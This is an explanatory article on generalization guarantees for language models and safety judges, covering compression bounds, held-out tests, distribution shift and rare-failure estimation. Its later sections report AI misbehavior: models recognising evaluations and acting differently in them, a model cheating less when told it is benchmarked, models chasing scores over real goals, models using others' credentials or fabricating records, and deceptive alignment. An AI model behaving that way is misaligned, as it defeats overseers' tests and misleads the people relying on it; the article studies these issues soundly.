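When examples are very scarce, even a prompt can be too long to give a non-vacuous bound. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) obtains such bounds for language models in this case by using priors with more information about which prompts are likely to work. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves more generally that performance on a sample carries over to new data if the number of examples is much larger than the length of the prompt. Once the prompt's length is proportional to the number of examples, there can be a different prompt tailored to every possible sample, so the guarantee no longer holds.

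A developer can certify a safety judge this way too. If the developer wrote the judge's instructions before drawing the examples, the instructions are part of the decoder and add nothing to the description length. If the developer revised them after seeing the judge's mistakes on those examples, the description has to include the revised text.

### Reasoning gains in 26 bytes

Very small adaptations can also produce large gains on tasks harder than labeling a response as safe or unsafe. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris and colleagues used TinyLoRA to bring a version of Qwen2.5 with about 8 billion parameters to 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, by training only 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes (208 bits). On harder competition problems, they kept 90% of the improvement from training while adjusting a thousandth as many parameters.

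This worked only with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training rewards successful attempts. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given solutions, needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to reach the same performance. This may be because a reward only indicates which attempts succeeded, whereas a written solution also contains wording and style that the model has to match.

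The paper's abstract reports accuracy and the size of the update but no generalization bound. We can estimate one using the Seeger–Langford bound. For a 208-bit update, 7,500 independent training problems and an assumed training error of 9%, it gives a population error of at most about 16%, or an accuracy of at least about 84%. This would be a far stronger guarantee than any next-token bound gives for a model of that size.

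The bound would also hold only if Qwen2.5 had never seen the problems. GSM8K is a popular public benchmark, and a model that had memorized the solutions might need only a small change to reproduce them. Even without contamination, 208 bits are too few to contain much mathematics, so nearly all of the ability must already have been in the base model, and the bound doesn't count anything stored there.

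## What a compression bound adds to a held-out test

Every certificate in the last section came from the same examples that trained the judge. A developer could instead set some examples aside, finish the model, and count its mistakes on those examples. This is much less work than compressing a model, and it usually gives a tighter guarantee.

### The guarantee from a test set

If the held-out examples played no part in training or in any choice about the model, the model counts as fixed in advance, and Hoeffding's inequality applies in its simple form. Let R be the model's population error rate and R̂ₜ its error rate on n independent test examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

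R ≤ R̂ₜ + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

For 10,000 examples and a δ of 0.05, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. A model that gets 10% of the examples wrong therefore has a true error rate of at most 11.2%, regardless of how many parameters it has. The sharper form, kl(R̂ₜ‖R) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n, lowers the limit to about 10.75%.

A held-out test bound is a compression bound in which the model's description has zero length. The decoder only has to be fixed before anyone draws the examples, so when the examples are held out, it can contain the finished model. If the examples influenced the model, the description has to encode that influence, and each extra bit means more data is needed for an equally tight bound.

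| Bits in the description | Margin with 10,000 examples | Examples needed for a 1.2-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| None (held-out test) | 1.2 points | 10,000 |
| 91 (adaptation of a safety judge) | 5.7 points | 220,000 |
| 100,000 | Vacuous | 230 million |
| 14 billion (7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 at 2 bits per weight) | Vacuous | 32 trillion |

### Holding out part of a small data set

Setting examples aside is a problem when there are few of them, because the model then has less to learn from. Lamb and colleagues present their certificates as a way to avoid this problem. They held out between 0.1% and 50% of each data set, computed the sharper test bound on the held-out part, and compared it with a certificate based on all the examples.

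With very small held-out sets, the certificate was lower than the test bound on every data set, by up to 27 percentage points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. The test bound became lower once the held-out set reached roughly 80 examples on Egida and 130 on OpenAI Moderation (about 10% of each), and 290 on Aegis (about 1%). On BeaverTails, the two bounds differed by at most 3 points. The certificate therefore has a clear advantage only for a developer who can't hold out that many labeled examples.

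A test bound can also cover a more accurate judge. On Egida, the judges with ordinary LoRA had error rates of about 10% but vacuous certificates. If such a judge got 10% of 79 held-out examples wrong, the test bound would limit its error rate to about 20%, whereas the best certificates for the heavily compressed judges were between 36% and 39.5%.

This calculation assumes that training on 10% fewer examples does little harm, and another experiment supports that. Lamb and colleagues chose among nine versions of the smaller Llama Guard, once by lowest certificate and once by lowest error on a held-out tenth of the data. On Egida, the version chosen by certificate had a test error of 20.4%, compared with 16.8% for the version chosen on held-out data, although the latter had trained on fewer examples. On the other three data sets, the test errors of the two choices differed by at most 0.6 percentage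 points.

The researchers emphasize that choosing a version by its certificate gives tighter certificates, which is true almost by construction. If the second version's error on the 79 held-out examples was also 16.8%, a test bound would guarantee an error of at most about 33%, even after a union bound over the nine versions. That is better than the 39.4% certified for the version chosen by certificate.

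### When nobody knows what a model was trained on

The same objection applies more strongly to the LLaMA 2 bounds, because they were computed on Amber's text, an enormous data set that the models may never have been trained on. Lotfi and colleagues point out that the bounds are valid either way, because the proof does not require a model to have been trained on the data used to measure its loss.

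If the models were never trained on Amber, the complexity term is unnecessary. Removing it would lower the 7-billion-parameter model's bound by about 1.2 bits per token, from 4.28 to about 3.1, and the 70-billion-parameter model would probably have the best guarantee of the three instead of the worst. A test on about 370 unseen documents would have a margin of about 1.2 bits, and 100,000 documents would reduce it to 0.07 bits. Such a test would also cover new documents, whereas the token-level bound covers only new tokens that follow contexts already in the data.

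If Meta trained on some of Amber's text, which seems likely for two large collections of public text, the plain test bound is invalid, because the measured loss might be low only because the model had memorized those documents. The complexity term limits how much of the low loss memorization can explain, since a description of 14 billion bits can't contain much of a text with 1.2 trillion tokens.

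An outsider can therefore use the compression bound without knowing whether there was any overlap. The bound holds for any amount of overlap because the description covers all of the model's weights. Overlap could invalidate the safety-judge certificates, however, because their decoder contains the base model.

This protection requires a data set that is large compared with the model. With 500 test problems, the size of SWE-bench Verified, the bound on the error rate is vacuous for any model description longer than about 1,400 bits, or 180 bytes. A compression bound on a whole language model therefore gives no useful guarantee for a contaminated benchmark of ordinary size.

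### Explaining a small gap instead of measuring it

Lamb and colleagues also criticize test bounds for not depending on description length. In their experiments, adaptations with similar error rates got similar test bounds even when their description lengths differed by a factor of 1,000. This is appropriate for a guarantee, because two models that make equally many mistakes on fresh examples should get about the same bound. The criticism makes sense only if a bound should also explain why a model generalizes.

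Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that a validation set measures generalization after the fact but gives little insight into its cause. They see a good generalization bound as a scientific theory that predicts how learning algorithms behave under many conditions and helps people design new ones. But their own theorem and an earlier one by Nagarajan and Kolter limit how far bounds can do this.

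### Classifiers that generalize but have no short description

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, examine guarantees that hold for all candidate models at once. Compression bounds are guarantees of this type because they use a union bound. The paper constructs a simple classifier that generalizes almost perfectly and proves that every guarantee of this type is nearly vacuous for it.

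Each input in the example has a few numbers that indicate its class and many more that are random noise. The classifier computes a weighted sum of all the numbers and predicts the class from its sign. One step of training adds every training input, multiplied by its label of +1 or −1, to the weights. The weights therefore store the noise from each training input as well as the real pattern.

With the values in the paper, the real pattern contributes 4 points toward the correct class. A training example gets about 32 more from its own noise, which the weights have stored, for a total of 36. A fresh example's noise hardly matches the stored noise, so its total stays close to 4, but the classifier gets both examples right.

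Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set produces a data set just as probable as the original, because positive and negative noise are equally likely. But the classifier gets every altered example wrong, because each now scores about 4 − 32 = −28.

With 95% probability, the guarantee has to hold for every candidate on a randomly drawn data set. The altered set is such a draw, and the classifier trained on the original set is one of the candidates. Its error rate is 100% on the altered set and almost zero on fresh data, so the guarantee has to allow a gap of nearly 100 points. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that this remains true even if the only candidates are classifiers that training produces, all of them accurate on fresh data.

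The argument applies to bounds that limit the gap in both directions, and also to bounds with a different penalty for each candidate. Description-length bounds usually limit only how far the population risk can exceed the training risk. But Hoeffding's inequality also holds in the other direction, so adding ln 2 to the complexity makes these bounds two-sided. The penalty in description-length bounds depends only on description length and the number of examples. Therefore, in this example, no code chosen in advance can reliably give the trained classifier a short description.

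If we set the noise weights to zero, the simplified classifier has only a few numbers left, its test error stays low, and it does have a non-vacuous bound. Nagarajan and Kolter argue that this bound would not fully explain why the original classifier generalizes, and their theorem shows that in this example the bound can't be extended to the original.

They conjecture that deep networks also combine a simple pattern with small fluctuations specific to the training set, and that compression gives good bounds by removing the fluctuations. Rounding the weights of the GPT-2 models made them forget random sequences first, which is consistent with this. If the conjecture holds for language models, a bound on a rounded model explains why that model generalizes but only partly explains why the original does.

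The evidence for the conjecture comes from small experiments. In the main one, a network with 100,000 hidden units learned to distinguish points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions. It classified fresh points well but misclassified an entire altered training set. Nagarajan and Kolter note that their results do not rule out useful bounds for training with explicit regularization, such as a penalty on large weights. Others later obtained guarantees of this kind in similar settings, but according to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), they had to study a substitute model or a restricted problem.

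They also criticized two established bounds for rising as five-layer networks were trained on more MNIST digits, even though the test error fell. These bounds depend on the size of the weights, which grew with the data. The criticism does not apply to most description-length bounds, because a code with a fixed number of bits per weight has the same length for any amount of data, so its penalty shrinks as the data set grows.

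### Why no bound is tight everywhere

Gastpar and colleagues call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the population risk for every training algorithm and every source of data. They prove that no bound computed only from the training set and the trained model can be uniformly tight when the model class is too flexible for the amount of data.

Suppose a class of networks can produce every possible labeling of 1,000 images, and the training set covers 500 of them. One algorithm fits those 500 labels and picks the rest at random, so on average it mislabels 250 images, or 25%. A second algorithm always outputs the same network regardless of the data, and that network happens to label all 1,000 images correctly. Both algorithms can end up with the same network and the same training set. Any estimate based only on those two things must be the same in both cases, so it is off by at least 12.5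 points in one of them. A valid upper bound must be at least 25%, which is 25 points too high for the second algorithm.

The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The theorem applies when the number of training examples is at most half the VC dimension, and any estimate then fails in this way for about half of the combinations of algorithm and source. Knowing the training algorithm doesn't fully remove the problem. Gastpar and colleagues show that in one family of problems with 11 classes, for certain algorithms that learn some of the problems well, any estimate of the error rate has a more than 40% chance of being off by at least 45 percentage points.

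They consider it debatable which published bounds the first theorem covers, but they would include some compression bounds, such as the one by Arora and colleagues. A description-length bound has the form the theorem covers because it uses only the training risk and the length of the model's code. Whether the class is flexible enough for the theorem to apply depends on the code. A class of 2ᵏ models can produce at most 2ᵏ labelings, so its VC dimension is at most k.

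The 80-bit adaptations of a safety judge therefore have a VC dimension of at most 80, which is far too small for the theorem to apply to 792 examples. A language model with 4 bits per weight and 20 training tokens per parameter has at least five tokens for each unit of VC dimension. This comparison is only an analogy because the theorem assumes independent labeled examples, but it suggests that the theorem doesn't apply to token-level bounds for such models either. The theorem probably does apply to document-level bounds for an uncompressed GPT-2, because there are 124 million weights and only 8 million documents.

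Even where the theorem applies, it does not show that a given bound is loose for a given model. A description-length bound can be tight for the few models with short descriptions and loose for all the others. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a bound for very flexible models state the sources or algorithms for which it is meant to be tight. For compression bounds, these would be sources that a model with a short description can predict well. Researchers find out whether written language is such a source by training a model and compressing it, since the inequality doesn't show this.

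The bounds explain generalization in a limited sense. They show that a good fit to the training data and a short description are together enough to keep the gap between training and test loss small, however the model was trained. A test score doesn't identify any property that keeps the gap small. But the bounds don't explain why training produces models with this property, and we need a held-out test to estimate how far the actual gap is below the certified limit.

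### Repeated use of one validation set

The test bound also has a weakness, because it assumes that the test results did not influence the model. Developers commonly train a model, check it on a validation set, change something and check again. After hundreds of rounds, the validation set has in effect become training data, and the best score may be partly luck.

Reusing test sets has done less damage in practice than the theory allows. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) cites two studies from 2019. In the first, researchers collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy fell, but improvements on the old test sets mostly carried over to the new ones. The second reviewed more than 100 machine-learning competitions and found little serious overfitting to the public leaderboards.

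Bertran and colleagues suggest that successful strategies can be described in a few words that specify, for example, the type of network, the optimizer and the batch size. If everything a researcher took from the validation set fits into a short message, the union bound only has to cover the possible messages. They tested this with AI agents, which, unlike people, can start again with no memory of earlier attempts. Every agent was an instance of Anthropic's Claude Opus, and the eight tasks included classifying images, predicting text and generating pictures.

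In one experiment, the agent received only one bit of information from the validation set after each attempt, indicating whether the new model was better than the best so far. The researchers allowed at most 50 attempts and seven improvements. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall among the remaining 49 attempts in about 14 million ways, which takes about 24 bits to specify. With 5,000 validation examples, the plain bound limits the gap for the seventh model to 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the first.

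This guarantee covers all seven of the agent's own models at once. A sharper version for error rates gave margins between about 0.6 and 2.5 points on the five classification tasks. The differences between validation and holdout scores were at most 1.9 points and stayed within the margins. Limiting feedback to one bit also doesn't seem to have hurt performance, since the limited agents did at least as well on the holdout data as agents that saw the full scores, on all eight tasks.

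### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

The other experiment limited how much information could be passed on from the search. An "explorer" agent saw full validation scores and improved its model over up to several hundred attempts. A "compressor" then summarized the strategy in at most 64 or 32 tokens. A fresh "reproducer" received only this summary, the training data and some starter code, and had to build a model without access to the validation set.

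The explorers reached a new best score 41 times. With 32-token messages, the reproducers matched or beat those scores in 38 cases, counting a result up to 5% worse as a match. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Reproducers that received no message only reached the level of the explorer's first attempt. In one language-modeling run, the explorer had made about 30 non-default choices. A 16-token message preserved its performance, but performance fell sharply with an eight-token message, which left out the batch size and two details of the architecture.

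For messages of at most B tokens from a vocabulary of size V, the gap between the reproducer's validation and population error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

√( ( (B + 1) ln V + ln(2/δ) ) / 2n )

Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is loose. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, it allows a gap of 19 points for a 32-token message and 27 points for a 64-token one. Even with 50,000 examples, it allows 6 points for the shorter message. The formula gives every string of tokens the same weight, although the compressor's messages use a narrow technical shorthand. As with the CLIP prompts, a prior from a language model could reduce the penalty, but how to build one for such messages is an open question.

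The bound also covers only the reproducer's model. If that model performs as well as the explorer's, this is evidence that the explorer did not overfit, but the bound still does not guarantee anything about the explorer's model.

The researchers also tried to make the method fail. They gave explorers access to the validation examples and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. Many trained on those examples, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. Reproducers with 128-token messages failed to match the explorer at all 38 of these checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64. This check is useful but easy to pass, because a reproducer without the validation examples can't train on them, whatever the message contains. The experiment doesn't show whether the method would detect a small advantage built up over hundreds of validation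 comparisons without training on the examples.

Both experiments assume that the agents knew nothing about the validation set beforehand. In 2021, Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang proposed measuring overfitting by the length of a message to a referee who knows the field but nothing that researchers learned from using the benchmark. Claude is not such a referee for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, because for years people have published advice about what works on them. A phrase of a few tokens may refer to a recipe that others had already tuned on the same test images.

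Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' prior knowledge could bypass the limits on information. They regard the small differences between validation and holdout scores as evidence that this did not happen, but for most of the tasks, both sets are halves of the benchmark's standard evaluation data. Prior knowledge of that data would raise both scores about equally and leave the difference small. The best evidence against such a leak is their gene-expression task, which uses artificial data with 20,000 features per example. They generated this data themselves, so the agents could not have seen it in pretraining, and the 32-token messages still worked.

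## What the guarantee leaves out

A non-vacuous certificate rules out pure memorization as the explanation for a good score, which a benchmark score alone can't do. Unless the sample was one of the misleading ones that δ allows for, the model must have learned something that applies to new examples from the same source. This holds whatever went into training, as long as the model's compressed description covers everything training could have changed.

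The guarantee covers only one data source and one model, which is often a compressed or distilled substitute for the deployed one. Token-level bounds also hold the contexts fixed. Concluding that a deployed model is reliable takes several more steps, most of which would also be needed after an ordinary held-out test.

### When the inputs come from somewhere else

Each safety-judge certificate from Lamb and colleagues covers only one chatbot setup and one source of prompts. Even if that source includes known jailbreaks, the certificate doesn't cover attacks invented later to get past the judge.

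In 2010, Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a limit on how much such a shift can raise a classifier's error. Let S be the source of the sample and T the target, meaning the inputs in actual use. As stated in *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023), every classifier h in a given class satisfies

error on T ≤ error on S + ½ d(S, T) + β

Here β is the lowest combined error on S and T that any single classifier in the class can achieve. The divergence d measures how differently pairs of classifiers disagree on the two sources. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) defines it as

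d(S, T) = 2 · max over h, h′ of | P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′) |

Suppose a judge has a certified error of 17%, and two judges in the same class disagree on 5% of the sampled conversations but on 35% of those in actual use. Then ½d is at least 30 points, so the upper limit on the judge's error in actual use is at least 47%, close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The judge's true error may be much lower, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is.

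Estimating d requires inputs from both sources but no labels. For open-ended use, even the inputs are hard to get, because nobody has a sample of what users will ask next year. The estimate is also a maximum over pairs of classifiers, and a very flexible class contains a pair that agrees on every sampled input from S and disagrees on every sampled input from T. The estimate is then 2, its highest possible value, and the bound is vacuous. The 80-bit adaptations of a safety judge form a small enough class to avoid this, given enough data, but finding the maximum could mean searching more than 10⁴⁷ pairs.

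*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that even a divergence of zero may not be enough, because β can still be large. For example, if a company kept its chatbot and its users but changed its definition of "unsafe", the correct answers would change even though the inputs stayed the same. Measuring β usually takes labeled examples from T, and a developer who has enough of those can test the judge on them directly.

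### Models that recognize a test

Test data may differ from real use in ways that a model can detect. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell 413 evaluation transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random evaluation transcript gets a higher "evaluation" score than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5, and the newest model in each closed-source family did best.

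An AUROC of 0.89 means that, at some cutoff, the model flags evaluation transcripts at least 53 percentage points more often than real ones. If a class contains two models that disagree on exactly the flagged transcripts, ½d is at least 53 points, and Ben-David's bound guarantees very little. Some of the signal may come from the choice of transcripts, though. In one comparison, all the judges rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores.

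These results show that models can recognize tests, but they don't show whether models behave differently in them. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety evaluations and in similar production situations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the evaluation tested whether agents respect warnings, and the production cases came from anonymized records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the evaluation, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The statistical margin for a test with 1,000 cases is about 4 points, so the source of the cases can matter far more than the sampling error that a bound accounts for.

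How the models interpreted the test may explain the gap. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified it as a test about warnings, and 22.8% of the time when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models. Telling them only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong objective shifted performance substantially in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched the production cases, and the sample was small, at six models. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models with better evaluation scores still tended to do better in production, so the test remained useful for comparing models.

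In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark reduced the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author describes this as very tentative work done in a couple of days.

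Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about how this awareness changed the model's behavior. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested.

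A model with a short description can still behave differently in tests than in real use. If the model can already distinguish the two, a rule that makes its behavior depend on the difference may add very few bits to the description. A certificate computed only from tests would be almost the same with or without that rule.

### What an average can hide

The population risk weights each type of input by how often it occurs. A model can fail on every input of a type that makes up 1% of cases, and this adds only one percentage point to its error rate. If the certified error is B and a group makes up a share w of the cases, the certificate guarantees only that the group's error rate is at most B/w. A judge with a certified error of 17% could be wrong about every conversation in Welsh and every conversation about medication, provided these together make up less than 17% of the total.

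The bound on the loss also limits only an average, so it can hold even if the model predicts some tokens very badly. With a smoothing share of 0.1, the worst possible loss for LLaMA 2 is about 18 bits per token. The 7-billion-parameter model's bound of 4.28 bits would still hold if 7% of redrawn tokens had this loss and the rest averaged 3.1 bits.

For a group named in advance, the solution is to compute a separate certificate from its examples. One percent of BeaverTails is about 3,000 conversations. If an 80-bit adaptation had a training error of 10% on them, the Seeger–Langford bound would limit its error on the group to about 18%. One percent of Egida is only eight conversations, too few for any useful certificate. Even if the model answered all eight correctly in a held-out test, its error rate could still be as high as 31%.

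Identifying all the groups that matter is much harder than checking many at once, which loosens each bound only slightly. For 100 groups, the union bound adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to the complexity term of each certificate, about as much as seven extra bits of description.

### Failures too rare to sample

A failure rate of one in a million may sound negligible, but a service that handles 100 million requests a day would fail 100 times a day. Suppose a model fails on a share p of inputs. The probability that n independent examples contain no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−pn) when p is small. To certify with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a failure-free held-out test needs enough examples to make this probability at most 0.05:

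e^(−pn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 20 / p ≈ 3.0 / p

For a rate of one in a million, that is about 3 million fresh examples.

A description-length bound allows a model with an L-bit description only a share 2^(−L) of the total failure probability. The condition becomes

e^(−pn) ≤ 0.05 · 2^(−L), so n ≥ (L ln 2 + ln 20) / p

For an 80-bit adaptation, the numerator is 55.5 + 3.0, or 58.5. For a billion-bit model, it is about 693 million.

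| Examples needed, with no failures among them | Rate below 1 in 100 | Rate below 1 in 1,000 | Rate below 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | 300 | 3,000 | 3 million |
| 80-bit adaptation | 5,800 | 58,000 | 58 million |
| Billion-bit model | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 7 × 10¹¹ | 7 × 10¹⁴ |

These are the most favorable figures, because they leave out the bits needed to encode the description's length. With the formula that Lamb and colleagues used, the 80-bit adaptation would need about 75 million examples. The square-root bound would require 29 trillion, because it does not tighten when the failure rate is low. A billion-bit model would need about 47 times as many examples as there are tokens in a 15-trillion-token training set.

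Even the held-out test takes a lot of work. It needs 3 million examples if there are no failures and about 4.7 million if there is one. Checking 3 million answers at one minute each would take a person 50,000 hours. An automated judge with an error rate anywhere near 17% can't replace that person, because its mistakes would vastly outnumber the failures.

### From loss to ability

The certificates for whole language models limit the loss on the next token, but whether a model can complete a task may depend on only a few tokens. Suppose a solution to a math problem is 1,000 tokens long, and ten of those tokens determine whether it is correct. If the model gives the right choice a 50% probability at each of the ten, it solves the problem about once in 1,000 attempts. At 90%, it succeeds 35% of the time. Going from 50% to 90% lowers the average loss by less than 0.01 bits per token. The certified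 gap for requential codes on ordinary tokens, estimated earlier at 0.7 nats (about 1 bit), is more than 100 times as large.

Within one model family, loss and ability can still be closely correlated, as Lotfi and colleagues found for four sizes of GPT-2. The correlation is weaker between models trained for different purposes, such as the base and chat versions of LLaMA 2. The certified loss also concerns predictions on existing text. When a model writes an answer, it continues from its own earlier tokens, so one mistake can lead to a context unlike any in the training data.

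Reinforcement learning moves the model further from what the loss measures, because it rewards successful attempts instead of accurate predictions of text. Morris and colleagues raised a model's math score with an update of only 208 bits. Adding those bits to a description of billions of bits would barely change the complexity term of a next-token bound, so that term can't be used to tell whether such training has taken place or how it affected the model's math ability.

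Later training can also change how a model approaches tests. Li and colleagues cite a finding that reinforcement learning aimed purely at capabilities led OpenAI's o3 to begin reasoning about how it was being assessed. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. A low loss on web text would not reveal either change.

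A developer can certify the success rate on a set of problems instead of the loss. The certificate then covers whatever counts as success under the scoring rules.

### Whether the objective was right

If the scoring accepts shortcuts, a low certified risk means the model will probably keep getting credit for them. The security company Gray Swan measured how often models pursue a high score instead of the task's real goal. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати*.

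A model can also learn the wrong goal from correct scoring. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) mentions two ways this could happen. In goal misgeneralization, a model acquires a goal that works in training but leads to unwanted behavior in new situations. In deceptive alignment, a model looks for clues about whether it is in training or deployment and behaves well only in training. Either model could have a low risk on the training distribution, and a valid bound would certify that low risk.

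Favoring short descriptions does not solve this problem. "Make the tests pass" may take fewer bits to describe than "write correct code". If both goals lead to equally good scores in training, the model with the shorter description gets the better certificate, whichever goal it has.

### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Developers can search for failures instead of waiting for one to turn up in a random sample. According to Infobae, OpenAI gives auditing agents large amounts of computation to do this, and the agents have found models that used other people's credentials or fabricated records. A search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it occurs. Wu and Hilton studied ways to estimate that probability.

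One of their approaches, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the output of interest more common, then corrects for the change. If p is the original distribution,

probability under p = average over q of [ p(x)/q(x) if input x produces the output, and 0 otherwise ]

Suppose an output normally occurs for one input in 100 million. If q makes every input that triggers this output a million times more likely, the output occurs in 1% of the samples. Each occurrence is weighted by one millionth, so the weighted average is still one in 100 million.

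The other approach, activation extrapolation, works without finding an input that triggers the output. Its most successful version takes the model's internal activity just before the output and splits it into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines each first part with every second part, so n samples provide n² artificial ones.

Wu and Hilton tested both approaches on transformers with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for random inputs such as strings of hexadecimal characters. They found the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs. The estimation methods could run it only 65,536 times. Both approaches were more accurate than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two.

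In theory, search can fail even when a probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but estimating that code's probability is easy if we treat the codes as random. Parulekar and Liu's *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports later experiments on the same small transformers. The search methods often estimated the probability of the rarest outputs as zero, while recombining activity tended to overestimate it.

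Their own method approaches the rare output in stages and multiplies the probabilities of the stages. For example, nine stages with a probability of one in ten each give one in a billion. When they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer one. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, the recombination method could do better because it errs on the high side, which a safety audit might prefer.

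These methods need far fewer samples than a certificate, which would take 3 billion failure-free examples to certify a failure rate of one in a billion, but their estimates carry no guarantee. The experiments cover only single-token outputs on formally defined inputs, while the failures people worry about usually involve long texts or sequences of actions. To detect deceptive alignment, Wu and Hilton suggest using an input distribution broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to anything that could occur in deployment. In principle, this would also address distribution shift, but it goes far beyond these experiments.

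### Proofs based on a model's mechanism

If researchers understand how a model computes its answers, they may be able to prove how well it performs without running it on every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for 151 one-layer transformers trained to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. The models attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copy the number that gets the most attention.

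There are about 17 million possible inputs, so the researchers could also check all of them and compare the result with shorter proofs.

| Type of proof | Approximate number of calculations | Accuracy proved, on average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92 |
| Treat the model's main components separately | 34 million | 95.3 |
| Also use the mechanism to simplify the components | 2 to 4 million | 61–70 |

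The last row covers the more successful of the shortest proofs, since others established almost nothing. Unlike a compression bound, these proofs hold with certainty for the specified input distribution and need no random sample. But they must allow for the worst case in every part of the model that the explanation leaves out. Small unexplained effects can then add up to a vacuous bound, even if they largely cancel out in practice.

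People also had to write these proofs by hand for each kind of model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate the work with a crosscoder, a network that describes the activity in many layers using a single set of features. The proof bounds the error of this description layer by layer, and every layer can amplify the error from the one before. If each layer could double the error, it could be 1,024 times as large ten layers later.

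Part of the error comes from multiple features affecting the same neuron. In a small model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total feature strength at a typical neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlap raised that share to 80%, but made its description of the model's activity about 20% less accurate. The resulting bounds are non-vacuous for individual layers of one type, but not for the whole model.
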